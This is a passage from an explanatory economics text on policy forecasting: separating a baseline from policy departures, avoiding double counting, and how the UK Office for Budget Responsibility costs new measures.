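The coefficient of −0.5 on d has to be the effect on national unemployment. If it were instead an estimate from a lottery, and g were +0.2, the right coefficient would be −0.3 and the forecast would be −0.1.

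It can be hard to tell x0 from d, because governments tend to announce totals. Suppose demand weakens and the ministry announces 1,000 new places, 800 of which officials would have opened anyway. Then x0 is 0.8 and d is 0.2, so the forecast is 0.4 − 0.1 = +0.3. A forecaster who treated all 1,000 places as a departure from the rule would predict −0.5. The baseline comes from years in which officials expanded training in every slump, so it already includes their usual response.

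Forecasters can also count a policy twice when they update a forecast. In the economy where officials respond to published unemployment, a thousand extra places reduce unemployment by 500 in the first month and 100 in the second. Before the policy starts, the forecaster should subtract 500 from the baseline for the first month and 100 for the second. A month later, the published figure is already 500 lower. A new baseline that starts from this figure already includes the second month's reduction of 100, because unemployment in this economy retains a fifth of its distance from normal each month. Subtracting another 100 would count that reduction twice. An intercept correction can cause the same double counting, since the latest forecast error may include the effect of the policy.

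Uncertainty about the policy effect may matter much more for the decision than for the forecast. Suppose the effect per place has a standard error of 0.2. With 2,000 extra places, this adds (0.2 × 2)² = 0.16 to a forecast error variance of 3, raising the standard deviation only from 1.73 to 1.78. But the minister would have to decide with a 95 percent interval for the programme's effect that runs from about 200 to about 1,800 fewer unemployed people.

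### How an official forecaster does it

The Office for Budget Responsibility, which has produced the British government's official economic forecasts since 2010, separates the two steps similarly. It first updates its forecast with new data while leaving policy unchanged. The Treasury then submits an estimate of what each new measure will cost or raise compared with that baseline. These costings allow for people's direct responses, such as buying less of something when the tax on it goes up. The Office examines them, asks for changes and decides whether to endorse them as reasonable.

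The Office estimates effects on the wider economy separately from the costing of each measure. It adjusts its forecasts of output, employment and prices for the measures as a package, often using fiscal multipliers, and then recalculates tax revenue and spending. This separation prevents a common form of double counting. If the costing of a training programme included the benefit savings from lower national unemployment, those savings would be counted again when the economic forecast lowered unemployment.

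Its baseline differs from the forecaster's x0 in one respect. The Office must assume that the government will do what it has announced, while the forecaster assumes that officials will behave as they usually do. For more than a decade after 2011, for example, official policy was that fuel duty would rise with inflation, but chancellors repeatedly cancelled the increase. Each cancellation counted as a new measure with a cost, although anyone forecasting from the chancellors' past behaviour would have expected it.
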